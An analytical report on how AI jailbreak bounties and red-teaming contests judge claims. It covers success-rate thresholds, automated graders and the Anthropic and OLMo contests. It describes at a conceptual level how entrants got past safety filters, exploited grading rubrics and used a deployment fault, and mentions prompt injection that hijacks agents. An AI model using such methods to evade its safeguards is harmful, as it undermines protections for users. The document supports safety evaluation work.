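Keeping all this is a burden, and Longpre and colleagues found that reporters want short forms while the people who receive the reports want detail. The forms they compared ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Seven fields are reasonable for a member of the public who notices something odd, but someone claiming $50,000 can probably tolerate a longer form.

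### What a 50% rule does in practice

OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacked agents leaves the number of attempts open, and that number matters a great deal.

Suppose an operator replays an attack n times and accepts it if at least half of the replays succeed. Assume that every replay has the same chance of success, p, and that no replay affects another. The chance of exactly k successes is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

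where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k replays succeed. Adding this up for every k from the pass mark to n gives the chance that the attack passes.

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 replays (pass mark 5) | Chance of passing with 50 replays (pass mark 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 1% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99% |

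Suppose an attack must succeed in at least half of its replays to earn a bounty. With ten replays, an attack that works 60% of the time fails this check about 17% of the time, leaving the researcher unpaid. An attack that works only 40% of the time passes in more than a third of cases. With 50 replays, these error rates fall to about 6% and 10%, respectively. More replays don't help much when the true rate is almost exactly 50%, because the result still depends mostly on chance.

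Small samples also make honest disagreements common. If an attack works half the time and the researcher and the operator each try it ten times, there is about a 50% chance that their success counts will differ by two or more.

The rule also needs to assign the burden of proof. If the researcher has to show that the true success rate is above 50%, with no more than a 5% risk of passing an attack whose rate is exactly 50%, she needs at least nine successes in ten attempts. An attack that works 60% of the time will meet that requirement less than 5% of the time. If the operator instead has to show, by the same standard, that the rate is below 50%, it can reject only attacks that succeed once or never in ten attempts. Two to eight successes are compatible with a true rate of 50%.

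As a compromise, the operator could start with ten replays and run another 40 only if the results are mixed. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed in two or fewer of the ten replays about 99% of the time, so the operator doesn't need all 50 to see that it misses a 50% threshold.

These figures all assume that replays are independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the library runs two versions of its filter and assigns each account to one of them every morning, and the researcher's prompt always works under one version and never under the other. The prompt's long-run success rate is 50%, but ten replays from one account in one afternoon will all succeed or all fail, and another 40 that afternoon would add no information. Spreading replays over several accounts and days, with the model version held fixed, makes the assumption more believable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends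 choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting both the success rate per attempt and the cumulative result, along with what the tester does if an attack succeeds early.

Universal jailbreaks are harder to reproduce because one method has to work on every question. Say the researcher's prompt reveals each novel's ending 90% of the time. A single pass through all ten novels succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If the operator allows three tries per novel and counts the best one, the same prompt works on all ten about 99% of the time.

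Many researchers who study jailbreaks count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires every attempt to succeed. Anthropic's "reliably" could mean either of these or something in between, and a prompt that easily qualifies under one standard could fail under the other.

### Should a rare success earn a bounty?

An attack that works 5% of the time has almost no chance of passing a 50% rule, and the operator may never see it work. The chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each try. At a 5% rate, ten tries give a 40% chance of seeing the attack work, and it takes 59 tries to reach 95%. For a behaviour that appears once in a hundred tries, the kind that Google's staff said they struggled with, it takes 299 tries to reach 95%.

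An attacker may be willing to make those tries. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI's 50% threshold is far too high, since a terrorist group seeking help with a weapon would need only one successful jailbreak. It suggests a much lower threshold, or even accepting a single case. The example doesn't quite fit OpenAI's rule, which is about hijacked agents, but a similar argument applies to them. If an attacker plants hostile text in emails to 1,000 people and it hijacks 5% of their agents, 50 people lose their data.

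Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely throughout a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A failure that happens once in a million requests would happen about 1,000 times in a billion. The researchers' method forecasts such failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. An operator with such a forecast can use reports of low-rate failures, so paying nothing for them is harder to justify.

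Operators still have decent reasons for wanting a threshold. According to the same essay, OpenAI's programme accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher shows that the result is "not a one-off fluke". That seems fair, because models sometimes answer forbidden questions without any attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model responded to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, and a manual check found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. A researcher who adds a preamble to one of those requests and keeps trying will eventually get a success that the preamble did not cause.

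In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues put 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries per request. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different graders, and Chouldechova and colleagues set the temperature unusually high and judged that many of their 160 requests weren't actually harmful. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from trying each request many times.

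Selective reporting makes this worse, even when the researcher doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Suppose she writes 100 prompts, each with a true success rate of 20%, and runs each one ten times. About three of them will succeed five or more times by luck, and she'll naturally submit those. When the operator tries them again, they will work only about 20% of the time. So the operator should count only new replays towards the threshold and ask how many other prompts the researcher tried.

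Repeated trials also take time to grade. Fifty replays of a ten-question challenge produce 500 answers, and an expert who spends five minutes on each needs about 42 hours. An operator can't do that for every submission. Replays of a hijacked agent don't need an expert grader, so a threshold based on repeated trials suits that kind of attack better than it suits jailbreaks.

These objections support asking for proof that an attack has a real effect, which is a much lower bar than asking it to work half the time. The operator could run the attack and the plain request 60 times each. If the attack succeeds five times and the plain request never does, luck is an unlikely explanation, because with no real difference between the two, all five successes would come from the attack only about 3% of the time. The researcher would have shown that her method has an effect, even with a measured success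 rate of about 8%.

Whether an attack that works only some of the time deserves a large reward depends on how much harm a success does and how much time and money each attempt takes. A single threshold for the success rate doesn't account for either. Suppose one prompt gets a library's chatbot to reveal a minor clue 60% of the time, but each attempt takes an hour of careful conversation. Another prompt gets it to reveal the ending of an unpublished novel 5% of the time, and a script can send that prompt for a cent. An attacker needs about 100 minutes per success with the first prompt and about 20 cents with the second, yet an operator that required a 50% success rate would reward only the first.

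An attack's success rate partly indicates how dangerous it is, because attackers have limited time and resources. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) treats success rate over repeated runs as part of an attack's quality for this reason. If the library locks an account after ten suspicious messages, the attacker with the 5% prompt has only about a 40% chance of success before she has to find another account.

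The success rate for a single attempt can mislead operators about which of two attacks is more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that, in tests on GPT-4.1 mini, the ranking of attack methods could reverse as the number of attempts grew. An operator worried about persistent attackers should therefore measure success over the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make before being blocked, then set the reward by how harmful the output is.

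## Experiments on grading whether an answer counts as a success

Before an operator can measure how often an attack works, somebody has to decide which answers count as successes. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so most jailbreak researchers use a language model instead.

Any grader can wrongly fail an answer, which costs the researcher her reward, or wrongly pass one, which costs the operator money and makes its safeguards look weaker than they are.

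### Complying, being right and being useful

Say a researcher asks the library bot who committed the murder, and it replies that the gardener did it out of jealousy. The bot has complied with the request, but if the niece did it, the answer is wrong and spoils nothing. If the gardener did it but the publisher reveals this on the back cover, the answer is correct but tells readers nothing new. A grader could reasonably pass or fail the answer, depending on whether it checks for compliance, correctness or new information.

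Jailbroken models can comply far more often than they answer correctly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where they could check every answer against a known solution. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A grader that checked only for compliance would have counted the wrong answers as successes.

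Studies differ in how they grade wrong answers. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) puts false or unworkable instructions in a separate category and doesn't count them as successes. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) marked an answer as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. Grading by intent makes sense for finding out whether a safeguard broke, while excluding unworkable answers makes sense for finding out whether anyone could do damage with the result.

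*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores usefulness separately. Its "enablement" scale runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means background or widely available information and 2 means specific information that materially helps someone do harm. A second scale, "legitimization", measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that encourages poisoning someone without explaining how is therefore a violation in this benchmark, but it would earn nothing in a bounty that pays for detailed information.

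### How the main methods work

The simplest method is to look for a refusal. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies counted an answer as a success unless it began with a stock refusal phrase. Under this rule, "I can't tell you that, but watch the gardener" counts as a failure even though it gives away the ending, and "Certainly! Somebody in the house did it" counts as a success even though it reveals almost nothing. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the grading methods of the time significantly overstated success compared with human judgment. One reason they found is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable.

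The StrongREJECT grader gives a refusal a score of zero. If the model didn't refuse, a second language model uses a rubric to rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, and the program combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Two other graders from 2024 were simpler. HarmBench trained a model specifically to recognise harmful behaviour, and JailbreakBench asked a general model for a single overall verdict.

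JADES, a successor from 2025, breaks the forbidden question into weighted smaller questions. It finds the sentences in the answer that address each one, scores them on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. If the question were about a detective novel, the culprit might count for 60% of the total and the motive and the weapon for 20% each. An answer that fully explained the motive and the weapon but never named the culprit would score 0.4. JADES counts anything between 0.25 and 0.75 as a partial success, so an operator that accepted partial successes would pass this answer. JailMeter, from 2026, extracts the parts of the answer that bear on the question and judges only those.

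A grader can also compare the answer with a reference answer, usually one from a version of the model without safeguards. This roughly measures how much of the unrestricted model's help the attacker got, which is what an operator wants to know. However, if the reference answer contains a mistake, the grader may reward an answer for repeating it. In a small test with chemical-weapons experts, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that a comparison method agreed with the experts on 88% of 120 pairs of answers. A rubric agreed on 75%, barely better than the 72% achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

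Rubrics and reference answers don't directly test whether a claim is true. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes graders with web search and a version of JADES that checks claims against Wikipedia. These checks should catch ordinary factual errors, but Wikipedia probably doesn't cover the details that matter most in a weapons bounty.

Experts can directly test whether an answer is true and useful, but this takes many people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recruited 46 technical and 32 operational experts to judge plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with at least two experts of each type assessing every plan. At that standard, a ten-question jailbreak would need at least 40 expert assessments, so an operator could probably justify expert review only for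 reports that win the top prize or narrowly miss it.

### Anthropic's pass mark

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic graded its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, which had ten questions. For each question, the process went as follows:

1. A model without safeguards answered the question five times.
2. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer by topic, usually finding 8 to 18 topics, and merged the five lists into one rubric.
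3. Anthropic calculated how many of the rubric's topics an unrestricted answer covered on average. The paper calls this number α.
4. If a researcher's answer was in code or in another language, a language model rewrote it in plain English.
5. A language model counted the topics in the researcher's answer, which passed if it covered at least half of α, rounded up.

Most unrestricted answers covered about two-thirds of the combined rubric. With a 12-topic rubric, α would therefore be about 8, and a researcher's answer would need to cover four topics, a third of the rubric, to pass.

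Counting topics this way can pass an answer that leaves out the main point. If a rubric for a detective novel listed twelve points, including the culprit, motive, weapon, time of death and hiding place, an answer that covered the motive, weapon, time and hiding place would pass without naming the murderer. In later automated tests, Anthropic had a language model make a final check that the answer addressed the original question, which reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. The bounty didn't include this check.

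Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful entrants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards. Some answers scored points by being very long, and the team believed that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unrestricted model's. They also acknowledged that the rubric did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from information someone could act on, which could have caused both false positives and false negatives.

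The results depended heavily on the pass mark. With the mark set at half of α, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions. When the team required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five. Anthropic scaled its payments by the number of questions answered at the lower mark, which favoured the researchers.

For a public demo in February 2025, Anthropic switched to comparing each answer with one from an unrestricted model. It used its own model, Claude, to judge whether the two shared enough detail. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanied the paper, Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

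That figure is low, and most users who ran into the problem just ran the grader again. But the figure leaves out mistakes that the grader would have repeated on a second run, such as consistently misreading a correct answer. Anthropic also regraded submissions from two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, which was sensible because a single grading error matters most to someone who has passed everything else.

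### How often automated graders disagree with people

Mu tested six graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. In the first set, three people labelled each of 400 answers, and the majority decided the verdict. JADES matched that verdict 92% of the time, StrongREJECT 90% and HarmBench 88%. The second set has 330 answers and leaves out refusals, which makes it more like the submissions to a bounty, because nobody would submit a refusal for payment. People judged 73 of the 330 answers to be successful jailbreaks.

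The table's counts for the first three graders follow from the percentages Mu reports for the second set. The last row gives the error rates that Maple and colleagues measured for the MLCommons grader, which combines several language models.

| Grader | Good answers it failed | Bad answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 8% (6 of 73) | 4% (10 of 257) |
| StrongREJECT | 11% (8 of 73) | 6% (15 of 257) |
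| JailbreakBench | 25% (18 of 73) | 12% (30 of 257) |
| MLCommons | 16% | 38% |

A "good" answer here is one that people judged to be a successful jailbreak or, for MLCommons, a violation. The MLCommons row isn't directly comparable with the others because that grader was tested on different answers and with a different definition of success. Its makers tuned it to miss few harmful answers, so it flagged more harmless ones.

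Both studies have weaknesses. Mu's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the JADES and JailMeter teams each supplied one of its two sets of answers. JADES still came first on both sets, including the one from its competitor, JailMeter. In the MLCommons study, nine people labelled the first 40 answers and one person labelled the other 819, so some of the grader's "errors" may only be disagreements with that person.

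*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. The study collected more than 6,600 human labels and tested four automated graders on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. One of them was HarmBench, which had done well in Mu's comparison. The difference probably comes largely from the choice of answers, because people labelled only those that a version of StrongREJECT had passed. That removed the obvious refusals and left answers that look harmful whether or not they are.

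Bounty submissions are similarly filtered, since researchers send in the answers that look like successes to them. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a grader with 90% accuracy on a general test will be right about 90% of disputed answers.

Agreement between graders can also be misleading. If 95 of 100 answers are harmless, two graders that call everything harmless will agree every time without assessing any of the answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in the "operational misuse" category, where graders often gave the same label but their agreement was generally low after correcting for chance. They agreed much more about violence and extremism.

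*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety graders with a check of whether the answer matched a reference. The four methods agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.56), but they showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many answers. That is good enough for comparing models, but a researcher with ten answers has too few for the errors to average out.

For *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety each scored 50 potentially harmful answers. They agreed closely, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *FUSE* claims only that its automated grader ranked answers in the right order, not that it reproduced the experts' scores. A bounty with a pass mark also needs accurate scores, because a grader that ranks every answer correctly but scores each one ten points too low can fail some that should pass.

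### When all ten answers must pass

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers, which is better than any grader in the table above. A researcher submits a jailbreak that truly works on all ten questions, and all ten answers must pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that she wins is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The operator would reject about 40% of complete successes. A complete success would pass 42% of the time at the JADES error rate and 17% of the time at the MLCommons rate. To accept 95% of complete successes, a grader could wrongly reject no more than about 0.5% of good answers.

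The same rule protects the operator against false claims. Suppose the grader also wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, and a jailbreak works on nine questions but not the tenth. To win, the researcher needs all nine good answers to pass and the bad one to slip through:

0.95^9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

With two bad answers, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

These figures change if she can submit again. In the table below, "one retry" means the operator keeps the answers that passed and lets her replace the failed ones once. "Twenty submissions" means twenty complete sets of new answers, each graded from scratch.

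| Questions the jailbreak truly answers | One submission | One retry | Twenty submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 60% | 98% | over 99% |
| Nine | 3% | 10% | 47% |
| Eight | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3% |

One retry is clearly worth allowing. With it, almost every complete success passes, as does about one near miss in ten. Anthropic allowed one retry for most of its first bounty and told entrants which answers had passed. With unlimited retries, a determined researcher whose jailbreak works on only nine questions would eventually win.

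False passes can also build up before she submits anything. If she generates 10,000 answers to a question her jailbreak can't solve, and her grader wrongly passes one bad answer in 1,000, she will have about ten false successes to choose from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that much of the apparent success of such attacks came from grader errors. Counting only new replays also guards against this.

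Real errors aren't independent. In the 2025 demo, for example, Claude's refusals to grade clustered on one question. If the grader misreads a particular researcher's format, it may fail all ten of her answers. In the extreme case, a grader with a 5% error rate misreads everything from 5% of researchers and nothing from the rest, so 95% of complete successes would pass. The true figure for a 5% error rate is therefore probably between 60% and 95%. Linked errors also make false acceptance more likely, because a grader that wrongly accepts one answer may wrongly accept all ten if they share the same style.

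If the operator required only nine passes out of ten, it would accept 91% of complete successes, but also 65% of jailbreaks that work on only nine questions. A better option would be to have an expert check each failed answer in any report where eight or nine answers passed. This would add little work, because at a 5% error rate the grader wrongly fails an average of 0.5 answers per complete success. Rerunning the automated grader on the same answer is less useful, because it may well repeat its mistake.

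### Should operators keep their rubrics secret?

Operators have two good reasons to keep their grading rubrics secret. A rubric like Anthropic's lists the key technical points of a dangerous answer, so publishing it would reveal some of the information the safeguards protect. People may also tailor their answers to a published rubric.

Anthropic's experience supports the second worry, but the best entrants still found ways to exploit the grading even though they learned only which of their answers had passed, not their scores. Secrecy may have slowed them down, but the grader still rewarded long answers. Outside critics might have spotted that problem earlier if they had known how the scoring worked.

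A researcher who is told only that her answer failed can't tell whether it was wrong, the grader misread it, or the rubric left out a valid alternative. If the rules also give the operator sole discretion, as Anthropic's do, she can't point to a standard that the operator misapplied.

Rubrics can be faulty. The reviewers for *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) rejected a rubric if it missed part of the harmful behaviour, drew an unclear boundary, contradicted itself or was too vague to apply. Nobody outside the company can run those checks on a secret rubric.

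The case for secrecy is strong for the answer key to each question but much weaker for the general scoring method. Maple and colleagues make roughly this distinction. MLCommons publishes its scoring scales, the rules for a violation, the stages of grading and the grader's error rates. It withholds the prompts, the names of the models that do the grading and their exact thresholds, so that developers can't tune their systems to the grader. Authorised auditors can see the withheld material, and Maple and colleagues suggest that such controlled access could help resolve disputes.

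Bounty operators could copy most of this. They could also follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, under which developers disclose the qualifications of human graders. In its sample wording, two experts with doctorates write a rubric, two others check it independently, and the developer drops the questions they disagree on. Operators could publish this kind of information without revealing anything dangerous.

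An operator could also publish a hash of the secret rubric before the bounty opens. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had made the rubric stricter after seeing the answers, though it wouldn't show whether the rubric was good.

### What a blind second opinion could settle

In blind regrading, a second expert judges the disputed answers without knowing the first verdict. *BARC-Bench* (2026) had three people review 300 runs by AI agents after seeing the verdicts of an automated grader, GPT-5.6 Sol. A majority of them agreed with the grader 90% of the time. *Beyond Binary Labels* used three experts who saw neither the automated verdicts nor each other's labels, and all three agreed on 97.9% of answers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with the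 grader and the second measures agreement among the experts. But the *BARC-Bench* reviewers may have been influenced by the verdicts they saw, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the grader was right than blind agreement would have been.

When an expert reviews a disputed answer, the operator should hide the grade, the size of the bounty and the results of the other answers. An expert who knows that nine answers have passed and that $35,000 depends on the tenth may find it hard to judge the tenth on its merits. The operator could also remove the researcher's name and mix the disputed answer with some clear passes and clear failures.

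A blind second grader is good at catching careless mistakes and gaps in the first grader's knowledge, but a disagreement between the two can leave the result unsettled. If both are equally accurate and equally likely to err in either direction, a pass and a fail cancel out. The operator then knows no more than it did before the grading and needs a third expert.

Experts who agree on the verdict may still disagree on the reasons. The nine MLCommons reviewers had an agreement score of 0.88 on whether an answer was a violation, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Two experts could therefore agree that a researcher's attack failed but give her different explanations.

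Blind regrading also can't fix a bad rubric. Suppose a detective novelist changed the murderer in the second edition, but the operator wrote its rubric from the first. The bot names the murderer from the second edition, and two careful experts who follow the rubric both fail the answer. To catch this, the operator could ask the second expert to judge the answer before seeing the rubric and again afterwards. If the answer passes without the rubric and fails with it, the operator should check the rubric before rejecting the claim.

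## What judged contests show

Bounty operators rarely publish how they ruled on real jailbreak claims. Contest organisers do so more often, because a contest has an end date and the organisers usually want to write about the results. Their accounts describe borderline rulings and rules and prizes that changed partway through. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the people who ran the contests, who had reasons to make their judging look good.

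### The OLMo contest at DEF CON

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to McGregor and colleagues, the entrants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. The judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety. They sat in the same room as the entrants, so an entrant who disagreed with a verdict could dispute it in person.

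The contest paid for flaws, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. That definition required a stated purpose and scope, so the organisers wrote a new model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately included claims that OLMo couldn't meet, writing that it supported all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter called WildGuard would block the harmful ones. A report had to meet three criteria: the problem was important ("significance"), the data supported it ("evidence") and it contradicted the card ("consistency").

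Entrants could therefore quote a public text to the judges, which participants in a programme with a secret rubric can't do. One entrant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card seemed to endorse OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model gave such advice readily and sometimes made things up. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, but the organisers hadn't shown it to the entrants. The panel changed the card, though many bounty operators would have called this a known issue.

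The panel had two days to judge 200 reports, so it started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It rejected most reports at the first check because it thought the flaw was insignificant. The panel wrote standard replies for these early rejections and more specific ones for reports that got further.

The judges needed outside knowledge for some verdicts. They consulted legal experts and sometimes had to find out whether a chemical formula was for something dangerous or illegal. Other verdicts were matters of opinion. The same answer could be harmless or harmful depending on why the user wanted it, and some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

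The contest software logged every prompt and answer, so an entrant couldn't try a prompt fifty times and show the judges only the three times the model failed. When the judges spot-checked the logs, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. McGregor and colleagues write that they would have barred those entrants from a commercial programme.

The software did not let entrants label each answer as, for example, "safe" or "unsafe". McGregor and colleagues consider this labeling the most useful feature they could have added. They had some automated scores, but the confusion these caused outweighed their usefulness.

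Volunteers also acted as ombudspeople, taking the entrants' point of view in discussions with the panel and helping to explain what was wrong with a report and how to fix it. The panel still made the decision. This help seems to have mattered, because few entrants had ever assembled a body of evidence about a model. The organisers had expected them to submit data through a programming interface, with a simple web page as a warm-up. Most of the reports the panel accepted came through the web page, after the two sides had negotiated what evidence from it would be enough.

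### Why one successful prompt wasn't enough

The panel's most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave only one example of a known kind of failure. Suppose the library publishes a card saying that its bot keeps endings secret 98% of the time. A researcher who gets one ending out of the bot hasn't contradicted the card, because a 98% rate allows for some failures. If she shows that the bot gives away the endings of 15 of the 20 novels by one author, she has found a pattern the card doesn't account for, which is the kind of evidence the panel wanted. A single failure might point to a wider problem, but it might also be the one bad answer among the many that an entrant had looked at.

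This standard surprised people because in software security one working example is often enough to prove a flaw. McGregor and colleagues describe an entrant they call the security engineer, who first submitted single prompts that each produced a harmful answer. He was frustrated when the panel refused to accept them as sufficient. Reports like his led the panel to create two award levels during the first day, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure.

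The $50 awards kept people interested, but they also made it profitable to produce single jailbreaks in bulk. If all 200 reports had been $50 jailbreaks, they would have used up the prize pool. At the end of the first day, the panel announced that single jailbreaks no longer qualified. From then on, a jailbreak had to demonstrate a more general failure, which could earn $500.

This frustrated the security engineer again, because he relied heavily on jailbreaks. After several discussions with the panel, he worked out how to show that WildGuard failed systematically. He won two $500 awards, a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work", and presumably seven of the $50 awards. His total was $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out.

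McGregor and colleagues believe that he wouldn't have persisted without the early $50 payments or the later, stricter rule. They recommend that operators pay mainly for systematic failures but also recognise a single good example in some limited way. That seems sensible, though it rests largely on one man's experience. The group also includes the judges who turned him down. They are open about their mistakes, including the flood of $50 jailbreaks, but an entrant who gave up on the first evening might have described the rule change less favourably.

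Researchers would have a serious grievance if a programme that pays $35,000 for a jailbreak changed overnight what earns money. At DEF CON, the sums were small and anyone upset could ask the judges about the change in person.

### A filter with the wrong setting

While reviewing the reports, the panel found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than it expected. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Nobody had told the entrants how the two parts were connected, and many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected this setting.

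McGregor and colleagues conclude that a model card should describe the performance of the whole system, including its filters, not just the model. In a bounty, a misconfigured filter also raises the question of who bears the cost of the mistake. The entrants attacked the system that the organisers gave them, and it failed. A researcher cannot know that an operator has misconfigured its own filter, so rejecting her report for that reason after she has done the work would be unfair.

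### Anthropic's private contest

Anthropic had a similar problem in its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, which ran for two months and worked much like a contest. The company received 800 applications, used its own model, Claude 3 Opus, to score most of them for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Using activity logs and a survey, the team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, and plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious end of that range.

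To earn the full $15,000, a participant needed one jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten questions. Nobody managed this, but Anthropic still paid $95,000 because it scaled rewards by the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of that went to people who filled in the survey. The rest comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work.

Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 17 were found not applicable at triage. The team excluded nine more because they were about the wrong subject, and another two because newer versions had replaced them. Some of the nine may have come from a misunderstanding about scope. Anthropic's announcement of the bounty gave cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples of suitable subjects, but the ten questions covered only the weapons.

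HackerOne's triage staff graded the answers by running Claude with Anthropic's rubrics, so both the model and the criteria came from the operator. If a participant thought Claude had misread an answer, another HackerOne employee running the same grader wouldn't have given her an independent opinion.

Anthropic required participants to include message IDs, the codes its systems attach to each exchange, so that it could check whether answers were genuine. If a report passed on at least two questions, the company used these codes to retrieve the original prompts and answers from its records and graded them again, so nobody had to make the attack work a second time.

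Anthropic allowed one retry, but only "for the majority of the program", so people who submitted equally good work at different times may have had different chances of winning.

The hardest ruling concerned a report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a fault in how it had deployed the system, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a long paragraph, after the filter flagged an answer as harmful. The company attributed the attack's success to this fault and announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

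That is a reasonable conclusion about the filter, which had spotted the harmful content. It is less satisfying as a verdict on the participant's claim, because the participant had attacked the system Anthropic provided, and a real attacker wouldn't care which component had failed. The footnote describing the case doesn't mention what the participant earned. To avoid this kind of dispute, an operator could state beforehand whether it pays for getting the forbidden answers by any route or only for defeating a particular safeguard.

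### Anthropic's public contest

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Claude graded the answers immediately, and the company left its filters unchanged throughout, so no update could break a half-finished attack.

The prizes and the announced results changed over time. Most of the dates below come from the change log that Sharma and colleagues kept on the contest's web page. Jan Leike of Anthropic posted the interim result of 9 February on social media, and The Decoder (2025) reported it.

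| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The contest opens with no cash prize |
| 5 February | Anthropic offers $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak |
| 9 February | Leike announces that one person has passed all eight levels but that nobody has found a universal jailbreak |
| 10 February | The contest closes and Anthropic begins confirming the results |
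| 13 February | Anthropic announces that four entrants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| 18 February | Anthropic names the winners |

Leike's post and the final result are consistent, because the contest had a day left when he wrote it. Adding prizes on the third day may have been unfair to anyone who had already tried and stopped, but nobody lost money that Anthropic had promised.

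Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system over roughly 3,700 hours. Its chart shows that the same number of people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried but never passed a question.

All four successful entrants had detailed answers to all eight questions, so Anthropic had only to decide whether each had used a single method. It ruled that a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because he had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the prompt substantially for some other questions. According to Anthropic, the other two entrants didn't meet the definition of "universal" in the contest guidelines. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*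 says they used several individual jailbreaks.

The objection about feeding in the answer is easy to defend. If a researcher tells the library bot that the niece had a key to the study and a grudge against the victim, the bot's naming the niece does little to show that the attack worked. The objection about changing the prompt is more a matter of degree. Any universal jailbreak needs some changes between questions, if only to insert the question itself, and the results page doesn't give a limit.

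Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000. The extra $25,000 went to the borderline entrant and to the other person who had passed every level but hadn't qualified for a prize. The extra money probably made the borderline ruling much easier to accept. The company published only the total, so outsiders can't see how much it thought a borderline success was worth.

They also can't tell whether the ruling decided who won the $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak, because Anthropic's results don't give finishing times. If the borderline entrant finished before Ismailov and Asanova, a slightly looser reading of "universal" would have made him the winner. Otherwise, it would have made no difference to that prize.

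Anthropic and HackerOne also described the $10,000 prize slightly differently. Anthropic offered it to the first person to pass all eight levels, while HackerOne wrote that it was for the first to pass them "with different jailbreaks". Someone who came first with a universal jailbreak could apparently have claimed both prizes under Anthropic's wording, but probably only the $20,000 prize under HackerOne's. Different people won the two prizes, so nobody had to resolve the difference.

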